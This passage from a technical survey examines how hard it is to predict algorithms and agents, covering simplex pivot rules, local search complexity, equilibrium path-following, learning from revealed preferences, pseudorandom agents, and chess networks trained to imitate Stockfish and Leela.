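Before these results, Disser and Skutella (2013), in *The Simplex Algorithm is NP-mighty*, asked what an observer could learn by watching a single bit of an algorithm's memory. They say an algorithm "implicitly solves" a yes-or-no problem if one can translate each instance in polynomial time into an input for the algorithm and a bit to watch, so that the bit changes during the run if and only if the answer is yes. An algorithm is NP-mighty if it implicitly solves every problem in NP.

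A long running time does not by itself make an algorithm NP-mighty. A program that counts down from a large number to zero takes exponentially many steps in the number's length, but every bit changes along the way. Checking whether a particular bit changes therefore reveals nothing, so the program is not NP-mighty unless P = NP.

Disser and Skutella proved that the simplex method with Dantzig's rule is NP-mighty by encoding the Partition problem, which is to decide whether numbers a₁, ..., aₙ can be split into two groups with equal sums. Their idea is easiest to follow in a simpler algorithm that sends goods through a network one unit at a time, always by the cheapest route. A route may also cancel part of an earlier shipment and recover its cost.

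They built a network in nested layers, and each layer doubles the number of rounds. In the first half of its rounds, a layer sends goods through two cheap links and the network inside it. In the second half, it uses two expensive links and cancels the inner shipments one by one. With n layers there are 2ⁿ rounds, numbered from 0, and the route in round j costs j.

They then scaled the numbers down, added aᵢ/2 to the cost of each cheap link in layer i, and subtracted aᵢ/2 from the cost of each expensive one. Round j now has cost j + s, where s is the sum of the numbers, each with a plus or minus sign. The binary digits of j determine the signs, so every combination of signs occurs in some round.

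A second copy of the network uses the opposite signs, so its route costs j − s. One extra link joins the two copies and creates a mixed route that costs about j. If s is not zero, one of the ordinary routes costs less than the mixed one. If s is zero, a tiny adjustment to the costs makes the algorithm use the extra link. The algorithm therefore uses this link exactly when the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. It uses the link for 1, 2 and 3, because 1 + 2 − 3 = 0, but never for 1, 2 and 4.

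On a modified network, Dantzig's rule goes through the same combinations, so it is NP-hard to predict whether the variable for the extra link ever enters the basis. Predicting the number of pivots is also NP-hard. In *On Simplex Pivoting Rules and Complexity Theory* (2014), Adler, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein constructed an artificial pivot rule whose path is PSPACE-complete to predict, and conjectured that the path of Dantzig's rule is too. Fearnley and Savani proved the conjecture that year.

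### Local search

The simplex method is a form of local search, which repeatedly replaces a solution with a better neighboring one. This leads to the best solution overall in a linear program, but in many other problems local search stops at a local optimum, a solution that is at least as good as its neighbors but perhaps not the best.

Suppose an organizer wants to divide people into two teams so that rivals are separated. Each pair has a weight that measures their rivalry, and the organizer wants a high total weight for the pairs on opposite teams. Each step moves one person to the other team. Computer scientists call this problem Max Cut with the "flip" neighborhood.

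The class PLS (polynomial local search) contains the local search problems for which polynomial-time algorithms can produce a starting solution, compute a solution's value, and either find a better neighbor or show that there is none. Ganian, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima*, compare two older ways of stating the task. In the usual version, an algorithm can find any local optimum by any method. In the "standard algorithm problem", the task is to find the particular local optimum that local search reaches from a given start, using a fixed rule to choose among better neighbors. This second version is a prediction problem, and it is PSPACE-complete for many problems in PLS.

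An early example is FLIP. A solution is a string of input bits for a circuit, its value is the circuit's output read as a number, and its neighbors are the strings that differ from it in one bit. *PLS-completeness of string permutations* (2025) uses the term "standard solution" for the one reached by always moving to the best neighbor, and finding it is PSPACE-complete.

Researchers use tight reductions to extend this result to other problems. An ordinary reduction between PLS problems guarantees only that a local optimum of the new problem translates back into a local optimum of the old one. The new problem might have shortcuts that bypass a long path in the old one. A tight reduction rules these out. It marks certain solutions of the new problem and requires each stretch of path from one marked solution to the next to correspond to at most one step in the old problem. Exponentially long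 paths and PSPACE-completeness then carry over to the new problem.

Manthey, Morawietz and colleagues proved in *Complexity of Local Search for Euclidean Clustering Problem* (2023) that the standard algorithm problem is PSPACE-complete for a common clustering method that moves one data point at a time whenever this makes the clusters tighter. From some starting points, every sequence of improving moves is exponentially long, whatever rule is used to choose the moves. *PLS-complete problems with lexicographic cost functions* (2025) adds tight reductions to further problems, including one about approximate Nash equilibria.

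These results depend on the weights. If every rivalry in the team problem has the same weight, each step increases the number of separated pairs of rivals by at least one. The search then takes at most as many steps as there are pairs of rivals, so an observer can predict the result by running it. Ganian and colleagues prove more generally that, for two broad families of problems, finding the standard algorithm's answer is tractable if there are only a few distinct weights.

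Even with equal weights, prediction is harder for an observer who doesn't know the starting point. Kobayashi, Kurita and Yamaguchi (2025) proved in *Finding One Local Optimum Is Easy* that finding two different local optima is NP-hard for Max Cut and several other unweighted problems. The observer can easily find one solution where the search might stop, but may have no efficient way to find a second.

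### Following a path to a Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is a pair of strategies, possibly randomized, such that neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. The Lemke–Howson algorithm finds one by moving from corner to corner, much as the simplex method does, but without an objective to improve. At each corner along the way, there is only one way to continue without going back, so the algorithm follows a single path until it ends at an equilibrium.

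Finding any equilibrium is complete for a class called PPAD. In the problem that defines this class, two small circuits describe an enormous collection of paths, with one circuit giving the next point on a path and the other giving the previous point. Given the start of one path, the task is to find any other endpoint of any path. Finding the other end of the same path is PSPACE-complete. Anyone can use the circuits to check that a point is an endpoint, but there seems to be no short proof that it belongs to that particular path.

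In *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010) used this second problem to prove that computing any equilibrium the Lemke–Howson algorithm could return is PSPACE-complete. If each player has n strategies, the algorithm has 2n possible starts, and one of them might have led to an easy answer. To rule this out, they put two copies of a hard game inside a larger one. Whichever start the algorithm uses, it leaves at least one copy unaffected, and the equilibrium in that copy encodes the end of the path.

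The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a procedure as a theory of which equilibrium players will choose. It starts with a simple game based on the players' initial beliefs, gradually changes it into the real game, and follows the equilibrium as it moves. This gives a single prediction for almost every game, but computing that prediction is also PSPACE-complete.

### Slow algorithms that are easier to predict

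Nobody knows whether any pivot rule always finishes in polynomially many steps. In *Lower bounds for ranking-based pivot rules*, Disser, Loho and colleagues (2025) ruled out a large family of candidates, the deterministic rules that keep no memory of earlier steps and use only rankings of the available pivots by list position, rate of improvement or total improvement. For inputs of size N, every such rule takes at least about 2^√N steps in the worst case. An observer therefore can't always predict the result efficiently by running the rule, but there may be a faster way to predict it.

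One slow algorithm tries every candidate solution in dictionary order and stops at the first that works. Like path-following, it can take exponentially long. But its answer is essentially an OptP function, like the value of the best knapsack packing, and computing such functions seems to be easier than solving PSPACE-complete problems. Goldberg (2015) explains in *The Complexity of the Path-following Solutions of Two-dimensional Sperner/Brouwer Functions* that an earlier solution is enough to refute a wrong claim about which solution comes first, while no such short refutation is known for a wrong claim about where a path ends.

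Goldberg calls it a "paradox" that the Lemke–Howson algorithm is efficient in practice even though the equilibria it finds are much harder to compute in general than the first equilibrium in dictionary order. He conjectures that, for every path-following algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem, computing the algorithm's answers is PSPACE-complete. This is consistent with these algorithms running fast in practice, since PSPACE-completeness describes only the worst case.

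The shadow-vertex pivot rule has a more predictable path. It starts with an artificial problem for which the starting corner is optimal, then gradually changes this problem into the real one, moving to whichever corner is now optimal. This can take exponentially many steps, but Adler and colleagues proved that if the linear program has no ties, an observer can determine in polynomial time whether a given corner is on the path. A corner is on the path if and only if it is optimal for some mixture of the two problems, which can be checked by solving a set of linear inequalities with one unknown.

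In the workshop, let the artificial objective assign a loss of 10 to each chair and table, so that making nothing is optimal under it. If the real objective has weight λ and the artificial one has weight 1 − λ, a chair earns 20λ − 10 and a table earns 30λ − 10. The corner with 3 tables and no chairs is optimal when λ is between 1/3 and 1/2, so it is on the path. The corner with 6 chairs and no tables would be optimal only if λ were both at least 1/2 and at most 1/3, so the rule never visits it.

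Other questions about such paths remain hard. Disser and Skutella proved that it is NP-hard to tell whether the solution of a gradually changing linear program ever uses a given variable. The path may have exponentially many corners, but each one is easy to check, and a single corner that uses the variable proves that the answer is yes. The question is therefore in NP for the shadow-vertex rule, but it is PSPACE-complete for Dantzig's rule.

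This predictability also helped researchers explain why simplex runs are usually short. One can find the average length of a path by adding up each corner's probability of being on it, but this requires knowing when a corner is on the path. According to Adler and colleagues, researchers in the early 1980s made little progress with other pivot rules because of this requirement, and succeeded once they turned to the shadow-vertex rule.

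### Why typical runs are short

In practice, the number of simplex pivots grows roughly in proportion to the dimensions of the linear program. An observer who has the solver's code can therefore predict its answer by running it, which takes a moderate amount of computation.

The best-known explanation is smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced in 2001. An adversary chooses the worst possible linear program, and then small random noise with standard deviation σ changes every number in its constraints. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method takes an expected number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the program and in 1/σ. Their bound for d variables and n constraints grew as σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶. Bach and Huiberts (2025) reduced it to about σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4) in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*. They also proved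 that the number of steps can't depend much less on σ for any simplex method.

Noise would probably ruin Fearnley and Savani's construction. Its clock has a reward that grows in proportion to 2ⁿ, while the order of the switches depends on differences smaller than 1. Noise that is tiny compared with the largest number would still be much larger than those differences.

However, the main results of smoothed analysis apply to versions of the shadow-vertex rule, so they do not show that Dantzig's rule is easy to predict on real problems. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) also argues that the noise is unrealistic. In most practical linear programs, fewer than 0.1 percent of the entries are nonzero, but the noise makes all of them nonzero. With noise added only to the originally nonzero entries, Bland's rule still takes exponentially many steps on a version of Klee and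 Minty's example. Real problems can also be more sensitive to noise than the theory assumes. In a standard test problem, independent random changes of 0.1 percent to the entries of one constraint make the original solution violate that constraint by 150 percent on average.

Bach and colleagues instead started from how people write and use simplex software. They read textbooks, manuals and source code, and interviewed developers. Good programs scale their inputs, tolerate tiny violations of constraints and slightly perturb the constraints' bounds. Under assumptions based on these features, they proved that a simplex method runs in expected polynomial time. An observer with such a program and the random numbers it used could predict both its path and its answer in the same time.

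## Predicting an agent from its past choices when it holds a secret or teaches by example

An observer who doesn't have the agent's program has to extrapolate from its past choices. This can fail because those choices contain too little information to determine what the agent will do next, or because they contain enough but take too much computation to interpret.

### An agent with a secret key

Alan Turing set up a small program on a computer in Manchester that answered any sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to an untried number. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1986) opens with this challenge and constructs programs whose replies are unpredictable in this way, assuming one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on a substantial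 share of its values. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate.

In their construction, an agent holds a secret key of k random bits and faces situations also described by k bits. The agent uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches k random bits into 2k bits that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin flips. It chooses as follows.

1. Apply the generator to the key.
2. If the first bit of the situation is 0, keep the left half of the result. If it is 1, keep the right half.
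3. Apply the generator to that half, use the next bit of the situation to pick a half again, and go on until the bits run out.

The final string is the choice. An agent with only two options can use the string's first bit. Suppose k = 2, and the generator turns 10 into 0111 and 01 into 1100. In situation 01, an agent with key 10 keeps the left half of 0111, which is 01, and then the right half of 1100, which is 00. A generator this small provides no secrecy, but with a 128-bit key the same procedure takes only 128 uses of the generator per choice.

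Comparing k + 1 versions of the agent shows why its choices look random. Version i uses fresh coin flips for the strings it holds after i steps, and the generator from there on. Version 0 is the real agent, and version k flips coins for every new situation. An observer who could tell version 0 from version k could tell some version from the next one, with at least 1/k of the advantage. Neighboring versions differ only in whether one layer of strings comes from the generator or from coin flips, so the observer could tell the generator's output from coin flips.

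Goldreich and colleagues describe the prediction problem as an exam. The observer asks for the agent's choices in any polynomial number of situations, then names a new situation. The examiner shows the observer the agent's real choice in that situation and a random string, in random order. No polynomial-time observer can pick out the real choice with probability noticeably above one half. When there are only two options, the observer therefore cannot predict the agent's choice noticeably better than chance.

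The agent's past choices contain enough information to identify its secret key. With two options, each choice eliminates about half of the remaining wrong keys, so about 140 choices almost certainly leave only the right 128-bit key. But trying every key would take about 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the general result that polynomially many examples are enough to learn any function that a small circuit computes, if computing time is unlimited. If P = NP, finding a key that fits the past choices would take only polynomial time, so claiming that the agent is hard to predict requires assuming at least that P ≠ NP.

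An agent can be hard to predict without being good at anything. Suppose a game has two equally good moves in every position and a player uses a secret key to choose between them. Anyone can match this player's results by flipping a coin, but predicting its moves without the key would take an enormous amount of computation. The copying argument gives only a lower limit on the computation needed for prediction, and here that limit is almost zero.

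Examples may be useless even when the observer can produce them without limit. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. By encrypting millions of messages, an observer can collect millions of examples of how the key holder would decrypt a ciphertext. If these examples were enough to predict how the key holder would decrypt a new ciphertext, the cipher would be broken.

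An agent with a secret can still be predictable, though. Suppose an agent looks at 100 switches and acts if an odd number of the switches on a secret list are on. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists, but each observation gives a linear equation about the list. Slightly more than 100 random observations are usually enough for Gaussian elimination to find the list.

Now suppose the agent does the opposite of what its rule requires in a random 10 percent of cases. Gaussian elimination adds equations together, so their errors accumulate. The sum of 50 such equations is correct only about 50.0007 percent of the time. Researchers call the problem of finding the rule despite these errors "learning parities with noise" and believe it is hard. An agent's mistakes can therefore make its rule much harder to find, even when the rule is simple.

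Generating examples can be easier than predicting the labels of given ones. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) uses the construction by Goldreich and colleagues to define a class of concepts that a polynomial-time learner can learn to sample from. If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time learner can predict the same concepts one item at a time with a limited number of mistakes.

### Learning from an expert's demonstrations

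A record of choices can also save the learner a lot of computation. A maze might have 30 forks in a row, with only one sequence of left and right turns leading to the exit and no sign of a wrong turn until the end. A learner exploring it alone may have to try about a billion routes, but one who watches an expert go through once only has to remember 30 turns, even if the expert took years to find them.

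Imitation by supervised learning treats each situation and the expert's choice in it as a training example. The learner looks for a rule that reproduces the recorded choices, then follows this rule in new situations. (Researchers have trained chess networks on engine moves in this way.)

Suppose the expert follows one of N possible rules, and the learner picks any rule that matches all m examples. A rule that errs in more than a fraction ε of situations matches m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The probability that any such rule matches all the examples is therefore less than N·e^(−εm). If 100 bits are enough to specify a rule, about 74,000 examples guarantee an error rate below 0.1 percent with 99 percent confidence. This guarantee doesn't limit the computing time needed to find a matching rule. The agent with a secret key also follows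 one of finitely many rules, but finding the right one is computationally infeasible.

The guarantee also applies only to situations like those in the record. A learner who copies a driver sees few examples of what to do when the car is half off the road, because the driver is rarely there. After one mistake, the learner may be in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another.

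Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the loss from imitating an expert can grow with the square of the number of steps in the task. Suppose the learner errs in 0.1 percent of the situations the expert encounters and, in the worst case, never recovers from its first error. It then makes about 5 wrong choices on average in a task with 100 steps, and about 19 in a task with 200. As long as errors are rare, doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the expected number of wrong choices.

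One remedy is to let the learner act and have the expert say what it would do in the situations the learner reaches. If the expert could recover from each mistake with limited extra loss, the learner's total loss grows only in proportion to the number of steps. This requires an expert who is still available to answer questions, so it can't be done with only a record of past choices.

More demonstrations can help too. If each of the m examples is an entire demonstration, and the learner's rule matches every choice in all of them, the same calculation limits the share of runs in which the learner ever departs from the expert. With 74,000 demonstrations, this share is below 0.1 percent for a task of any length, provided 100 bits still specify the whole rule. The quadratic growth comes from knowing only the average error per step.

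### When exploring costs more than learning from data

*Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) compares two tasks for a learner in an unfamiliar environment. The environment is a "block" Markov decision process, in which each rich observation, such as a camera image, comes from one of a small number of hidden states. For example, a robot in a ten-room building might see millions of different images, but what happens next depends only on its room and its action. A decoding function, unknown to the robot, maps each image to a room.

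In the exploration task, the learner must find a set of policies that together reach every reachable hidden state. In the regression task, the learner gets images labeled 0 or 1. The average label depends only on the hidden state, and the learner must estimate this average for new images.

Let H be the number of steps in an episode, A the number of actions, S the number of hidden states and |Φ| the number of possible decoding functions. For any constant C, Golowich and colleagues construct a family of environments in which exploration takes at least (H·A·S·log|Φ|)^C times as long as regression. They assume that learning parities with noise becomes superpolynomially harder as the noise approaches pure coin flipping. They prove that regression in these environments is no harder than learning parities with low noise, and that exploration is at least as hard as learning them with high noise.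 The observations within an episode depend on each other, so they also had to prove that the parity problem stays hard when the noise is weakly correlated within small batches.

The regression task covers only data that some policy could produce in one of these environments. A separate result shows that even a learner who is given solutions to regression problems has no efficient general method for finding a policy with high reward.

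The "prediction" in the paper's title means regression, not forecasting an agent's choices, so the theorem does not show that predicting an optimizer is easier than optimizing. But a learner can use regression to copy an expert whose actions depend only on the hidden state and the step. For each step and action, the learner uses images from the expert's demonstrations to predict whether the expert took that action, then combines these predictions into a copy of the expert. In these environments, a learner with demonstrations that reach every hidden state can learn to reach them too, with much less computation than exploring would take.

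### Predicting what a consumer will buy

Economists often know what a person bought and at what prices, but not what the person wants. In Paul Samuelson's 1938 theory of revealed preference, someone who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals that they prefer the first.

Suppose apples cost 2 and loaves of bread cost 1, and a shopper buys three apples and one loaf for 7. The next day apples cost 1 and bread costs 2, and the shopper buys one apple and three loaves, again for 7. On each day, the other basket would have cost only 5. The shopper has revealed a preference for each basket over the other, so no fixed utility function explains both purchases. By Afriat's theorem, apart from ties, a finite record of purchases fits some utility function exactly when it contains no such cycle of preferences, of any length. Checking for cycles takes polynomial time.

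Real records usually contain cycles. An observer could then look for the fewest purchases to discard so that the rest fit a utility function. Boodaghians and Vetta (2015), in *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs*, proved that this takes polynomial time with two goods but is NP-complete with three. With two goods, every cycle contains a pair of purchases that directly contradict each other, so the observer only has to discard enough purchases to break up these pairs.

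A utility function that explains every past purchase may still be useless for prediction. For example, suppose 20 budget lines each touch a curve of equally good combinations of two goods at a different point. On each line, the consumer might buy a combination slightly to the left or right of that point. If these shifts are small enough, each combination is affordable only under its own budget, so the purchases reveal no preference for one combination over another. All 2²⁰ left-right patterns therefore fit some utility function, and seeing 19 of the purchases gives no information about which side the twentieth will be on.

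Beigman and Vohra proved more generally that without restrictions on the utility function, no algorithm can guarantee useful predictions from any finite number of purchases, even with unlimited computing time. The purchases don't contain the information needed for prediction, unlike the past choices of the agent with a secret key. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012) start from this result in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*.

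Restrictions can make prediction easy. Zadimoghaddam and Roth consider a consumer for whom each unit of a good has a fixed value, whatever else is in the basket. The goods are divisible and available in limited amounts, so the consumer does best by buying them in order of value relative to price, highest first, until the money runs out. An observer only has to learn the ratios between the values. If tea costs 3 and coffee costs 2, and the consumer buys all the available tea but no coffee, tea must be worth at least 1.5 times as much as coffee. If the consumer also buys coffee first when tea costs 4 and coffee costs 2, tea is worth at most twice as much. The observer can then predict that the consumer will buy tea first when tea costs 5 and coffee costs 4, but can't predict which the consumer will buy first when tea costs 9 and coffee costs 5.

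With n goods, about n²·ln(n²/δ)/δ purchases are enough, up to a constant factor, to predict the exact basket with probability 1 − δ. For ten goods and 95 percent accuracy, this is about 15,000 before the constant factor. Future prices and budgets must come from the same distribution as past ones. Zadimoghaddam and Roth extend the method to goods whose value diminishes smoothly as the consumer gets more of them, as long as each good's value doesn't depend on the others.

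Many utility functions lead to the same choices, so it is possible to predict the consumer without finding the true one. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, note that a sequence of utility functions can fit larger and larger sets of choices without approaching the function that produced them. They prove that the true function can be recovered in many standard models of choice between uncertain payments of money, where everyone prefers an option that pays more in every case.

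### An easy explanation for a hard choice

If a consumer's utility function is complicated enough, finding the best affordable basket is NP-hard. Yet the purchases of someone who always finds it can't be told apart from those of someone with simpler preferences. In *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (2010), Echenique, Golovin and Wierman proved that any data set consistent with some utility-maximizing consumer is also consistent with one whose utility function takes only polynomial time to maximize. Their companion note, *Complexity and economics* (2011), adds that this function is easy to maximize under every budget, including those the consumer never faced.

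Afriat's theorem suggests why for divisible goods. Afriat constructs a utility function from a record of purchases by taking the lowest of several linear functions, one for each purchase. Finding the best affordable basket under this function is a linear program, which is easy to solve.

An observer can't efficiently predict every consumer by fitting an easily maximized utility function to past purchases and maximizing it. Zadimoghaddam and Roth explain that if the fitted function predicted a consumer whose problem was intractable, the observer could use it to solve that problem efficiently, which is the copying argument again. The function matches every recorded purchase, but it must get some future ones wrong, and many of them if the consumer's problem is hard on average and not only in the worst case. It also tends to overfit, because its description grows with the record.

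When choices involve risk, an observer can learn more from assuming that the consumer has limited computing time, provided the assumption applies to every possible menu and not just those in a finite record. *Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2023) considers people who make many decisions at once, such as investors choosing among thousands of shares. Suppose an investor maximizes expected utility, takes only polynomial time and treats income from different shares as interchangeable. If P ≠ NP, the investor must decide about each share without regard to the others, because caring about the risk to total income would generally make the problem intractable. An observer can therefore predict each decision separately.

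But people with limited computing time might do better by not maximizing any utility function exactly. Camara shows that, for many objectives, a fast method can guarantee at least half of the best possible result. Under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, no fast method whose choices maximize the expected value of some utility function can guarantee any fixed fraction of that best result. An observer who assumes that such a person maximizes expected utility will therefore mispredict some choices, no matter how many past choices the observer has seen.

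## Predicting a chess engine without searching

A chess engine normally chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, and anyone with its program can predict the move by running the same search. An engine can also supply as many examples of its choices as a learner wants, and researchers have trained neural networks to predict good engine moves from the position alone. These networks play strong chess but often choose a different move from the engine.

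### Perfect play on large boards

In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein generalized chess to n-by-n boards with more pieces and proved that deciding whether White can force a win from a given position is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time 2^p(n) for some polynomial p. Some of these problems are provably outside P, so no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether White can force a win. This conclusion doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

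Showing that naming a best move is hard takes more care. Suppose an observer can predict, in polynomial time per move, how two perfect players will play if they win as fast as possible when they can and otherwise hold out as long as possible. The observer could find out who wins by playing the predicted moves against each other, but the game might last for exponentially many moves. The observer would therefore know the best move at every turn but have no quick way to tell whether it wins.

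Such a predictor would still imply that EXPTIME equals PSPACE. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it. An observer could use the predictor to play out the game and see who wins, storing only the current position and a count of the moves. This takes only polynomial memory, so deciding who wins would be in PSPACE. A single predicted move would be enough in a position where White must either enter the hard game or accept a draw, and accepts the draw unless entering wins. But the 1981 theorem alone doesn't guarantee that such chess positions exist.

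The difficulty disappears if a game is drawn after some polynomial number of moves without a capture or a pawn move, similar to the fifty-move rule in ordinary chess. Every game then has polynomial length, so playing out the predicted moves determines the winner in polynomial time. Predicting perfect players is therefore at least as hard as deciding who wins, apart from this polynomial overhead.

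These results concern perfect players on growing boards. Real engines play on the ordinary board and make mistakes.

### A network trained on Stockfish's searches

Amortized planning means training a network on the results of many searches so that it can later produce answers without searching. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried this on the results of searches by Stockfish 16, then the strongest publicly available engine.

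1. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess, most of them between human players, and extracted about 530 million different positions.
2. Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position and estimated the player's chance of winning after it. This gave 15.3 billion scores.
3. They trained a network to take a position and a move and predict which of 128 equal bands Stockfish's score fell into.
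4. To choose a move, the network scores each legal move separately and picks the one with the highest expected score. It never examines the opponent's replies.

The researchers trained networks with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters. On about 62,000 positions from other games, they picked Stockfish's top move 64.2, 68.5 and 69.4 percent of the time. Only about 15 percent of these positions also occurred in the training data, mostly from the first few moves, so the networks can't have reached this accuracy by memorization.

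The largest network's 69.4 percent accuracy is low for predicting exact moves. If each prediction were independently right with this probability, the network would predict all of Stockfish's moves in a forty-move game about once in two million games. But playing a wrongly predicted move often does little harm, because several moves can be nearly equally good.

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast) games against humans on Lichess, a grandmaster-level rating on that site. Against other programs, it was much weaker than the Stockfish setup that produced its training data, with a rating of 2299 compared with 2713. On the Elo scale, a 400-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of about 91 percent. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that bots punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than humans do, and that ratings from games against humans and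 against bots may not be comparable.

The network also had some help from Stockfish. When it was far ahead, many moves could fall into the top band, and it then switched between different ways of winning. So when its five best moves all scored above 99 percent, the researchers checked the position with Stockfish and, if Stockfish's evaluation agreed, played Stockfish's move.

Predicting the choice directly worked less well than predicting the scores. Among small networks trained on a million games, the one that predicted scores picked Stockfish's move 63.0 percent of the time, and one trained only on Stockfish's top moves picked it 56.7 percent of the time. The score network had about 30 times as many training examples, but even with equal numbers the move network was about 250 Elo points weaker. Ruoss and colleagues suspect this is because a record of the best move leaves out how good the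 alternatives were.

They concluded that perfect distillation of Stockfish was not yet possible. Some of the mismatch may be impossible to remove, because Stockfish's choice depended on more than the position. Its search had a time limit, so it got further on a faster machine. The researchers also kept Stockfish's stored results from one move to the next, so its scores depended on the order in which it evaluated the moves. A network given only the position can't reproduce these effects.

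### Stronger networks since 2024

Later networks play better with much less computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network on games that the engine Leela Chess Zero played against itself. Leela combines a neural network with a search, and the new network learned to predict how often the search would examine each move. The new network treats each square as a separate unit, and the connections between squares adapt to the way pieces move.

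They compared it with the three networks from 2024, using the earlier rating of the largest one to set the scale:

| Network | How it chooses | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 9M | Scores each legal move | 2044 | 86.2% | 14 billion |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 136M | Scores each legal move | 2257 | 92.7% | 215 billion |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270M | Scores each legal move | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
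| Monroe and colleagues, 191M | Evaluates the position once | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Monroe and colleagues, 191M | Scores each legal move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |

With a single evaluation, the newer network was slightly stronger than the largest 2024 network and used about one fifty-sixth as many operations. But it learned from Leela, so its higher rating isn't evidence that it predicts Stockfish better. Monroe and colleagues note that perfectly predicting Leela's moves is also impossible, because Leela's self-play is partly random and some positions have several best moves.

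In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski trained a network from the same family further by having it play against itself without search, which added at most about 17 Elo points. They avoid calling any of these networks "grandmaster" level, since the evidence comes from online blitz and games between programs, and nobody has tested the networks at classical time controls. The ratings also depend heavily on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) rated the three 2024 networks between 2403 and 2584 against Stockfish, and the 136-million-parameter network scored higher than the largest one.

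Search still adds a lot of strength. One network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) had a rating of 1658 when it played its first choice without searching, and 3251 with 100,000 searches per move. The gains diminish as search increases, with the last tenfold increase adding 137 points. By the copying argument, anyone who could predict the searching version's moves exactly could also play at 3251. None of the networks above comes close to that rating without search, although ratings from different tests aren't directly comparable.

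### What each prediction costs

In Ruoss and colleagues' tests, the largest network took 57 milliseconds per move on average. The Stockfish setup that had produced its training data took about 1.5 seconds, or 27 times as long, because it spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move. (The difference in total computation may be smaller or larger, since the network ran on a specialized AI chip and Stockfish is designed for ordinary processors.)

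A single copy of Stockfish would need about 24 years to produce the 15.3 billion scores for the training data at 50 milliseconds each. Each prediction saves about 1.47 seconds, so the network has to make about 520 million predictions, enough for 13 million games of forty moves, to save as much time as Stockfish spent on the training data. The number of predictions is close to the number of positions in the training data because scoring each position took one full Stockfish decision.

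Training the network raises the break-even point further. The largest network went through about 41 billion training examples on 128 AI chips, and learning from an example takes more computation than evaluating a move.

Sometimes a predictor can be trained on searches that were already run for another reason. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained an earlier network on 500 million games that Leela had played against itself. Each game had about 200 positions, and Leela searched about 600 positions for each move, so the searches examined roughly 60 trillion positions in total. These searches came from an older effort to improve Leela itself, so the only additional computation needed to make a predictor was for training it.

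When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish ten times as long per move to generate training data, a small network (9 million parameters) improved only from 62.2 to 63.0 percent accuracy at predicting Stockfish's choices, and its accuracy on puzzles fell slightly.

### Where the networks fail

Networks that don't search do worst in positions that need long, exact calculation. Miłosz and colleagues tested Leela's released network on positions with a forced checkmate. On every turn, it had to choose a move that kept the mate available.

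| Moves to checkmate | Positions solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

Longer mates require more correct moves in a row, which explains part of the decline. But the average success rate per move also falls, from 99.9 percent for mates in one to about 90 percent for mates in five.

The same network solved 93.9 percent of a broad set of puzzles but only 60 percent of those that humans find hardest. Training it specifically on puzzles raised these figures to 96.8 and 68 percent but made it about 260 Elo points weaker in ordinary games. So accuracy on positions that need calculation is a poor substitute for accuracy across whole games.

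Chess masters who examined the 2024 network's games found that when it lost to other programs, the cause was usually a single tactical mistake. In one game, it rated giving up a rook for a knight well above its other moves and evaluated the outcome as better for Black. Stockfish rated White's position as better, and the masters agreed after analyzing it. On the next move, the network's evaluation changed to match Stockfish's.

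These networks also play worse in unfamiliar kinds of position. The smallest 2024 network had a Lichess rating of 2054 in ordinary chess but only 1539 in a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Stockfish can search from any of these starting positions, but the ordinary games used to train the network contain few positions like them.

Searching doesn't always make an evaluation more accurate, however. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela saved a lost position by building a fortress, an arrangement the stronger side cannot break through. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated its own side as winning, with an advantage of +7. Their network, without searching, estimated a 76 percent chance of a draw and found the only move that held the draw. In positions like this, improving a network's chess can make it worse at predicting Stockfish.

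### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that doesn't run a search program might still use future moves in its internal calculations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in one of Leela's networks, which has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each square of the board.

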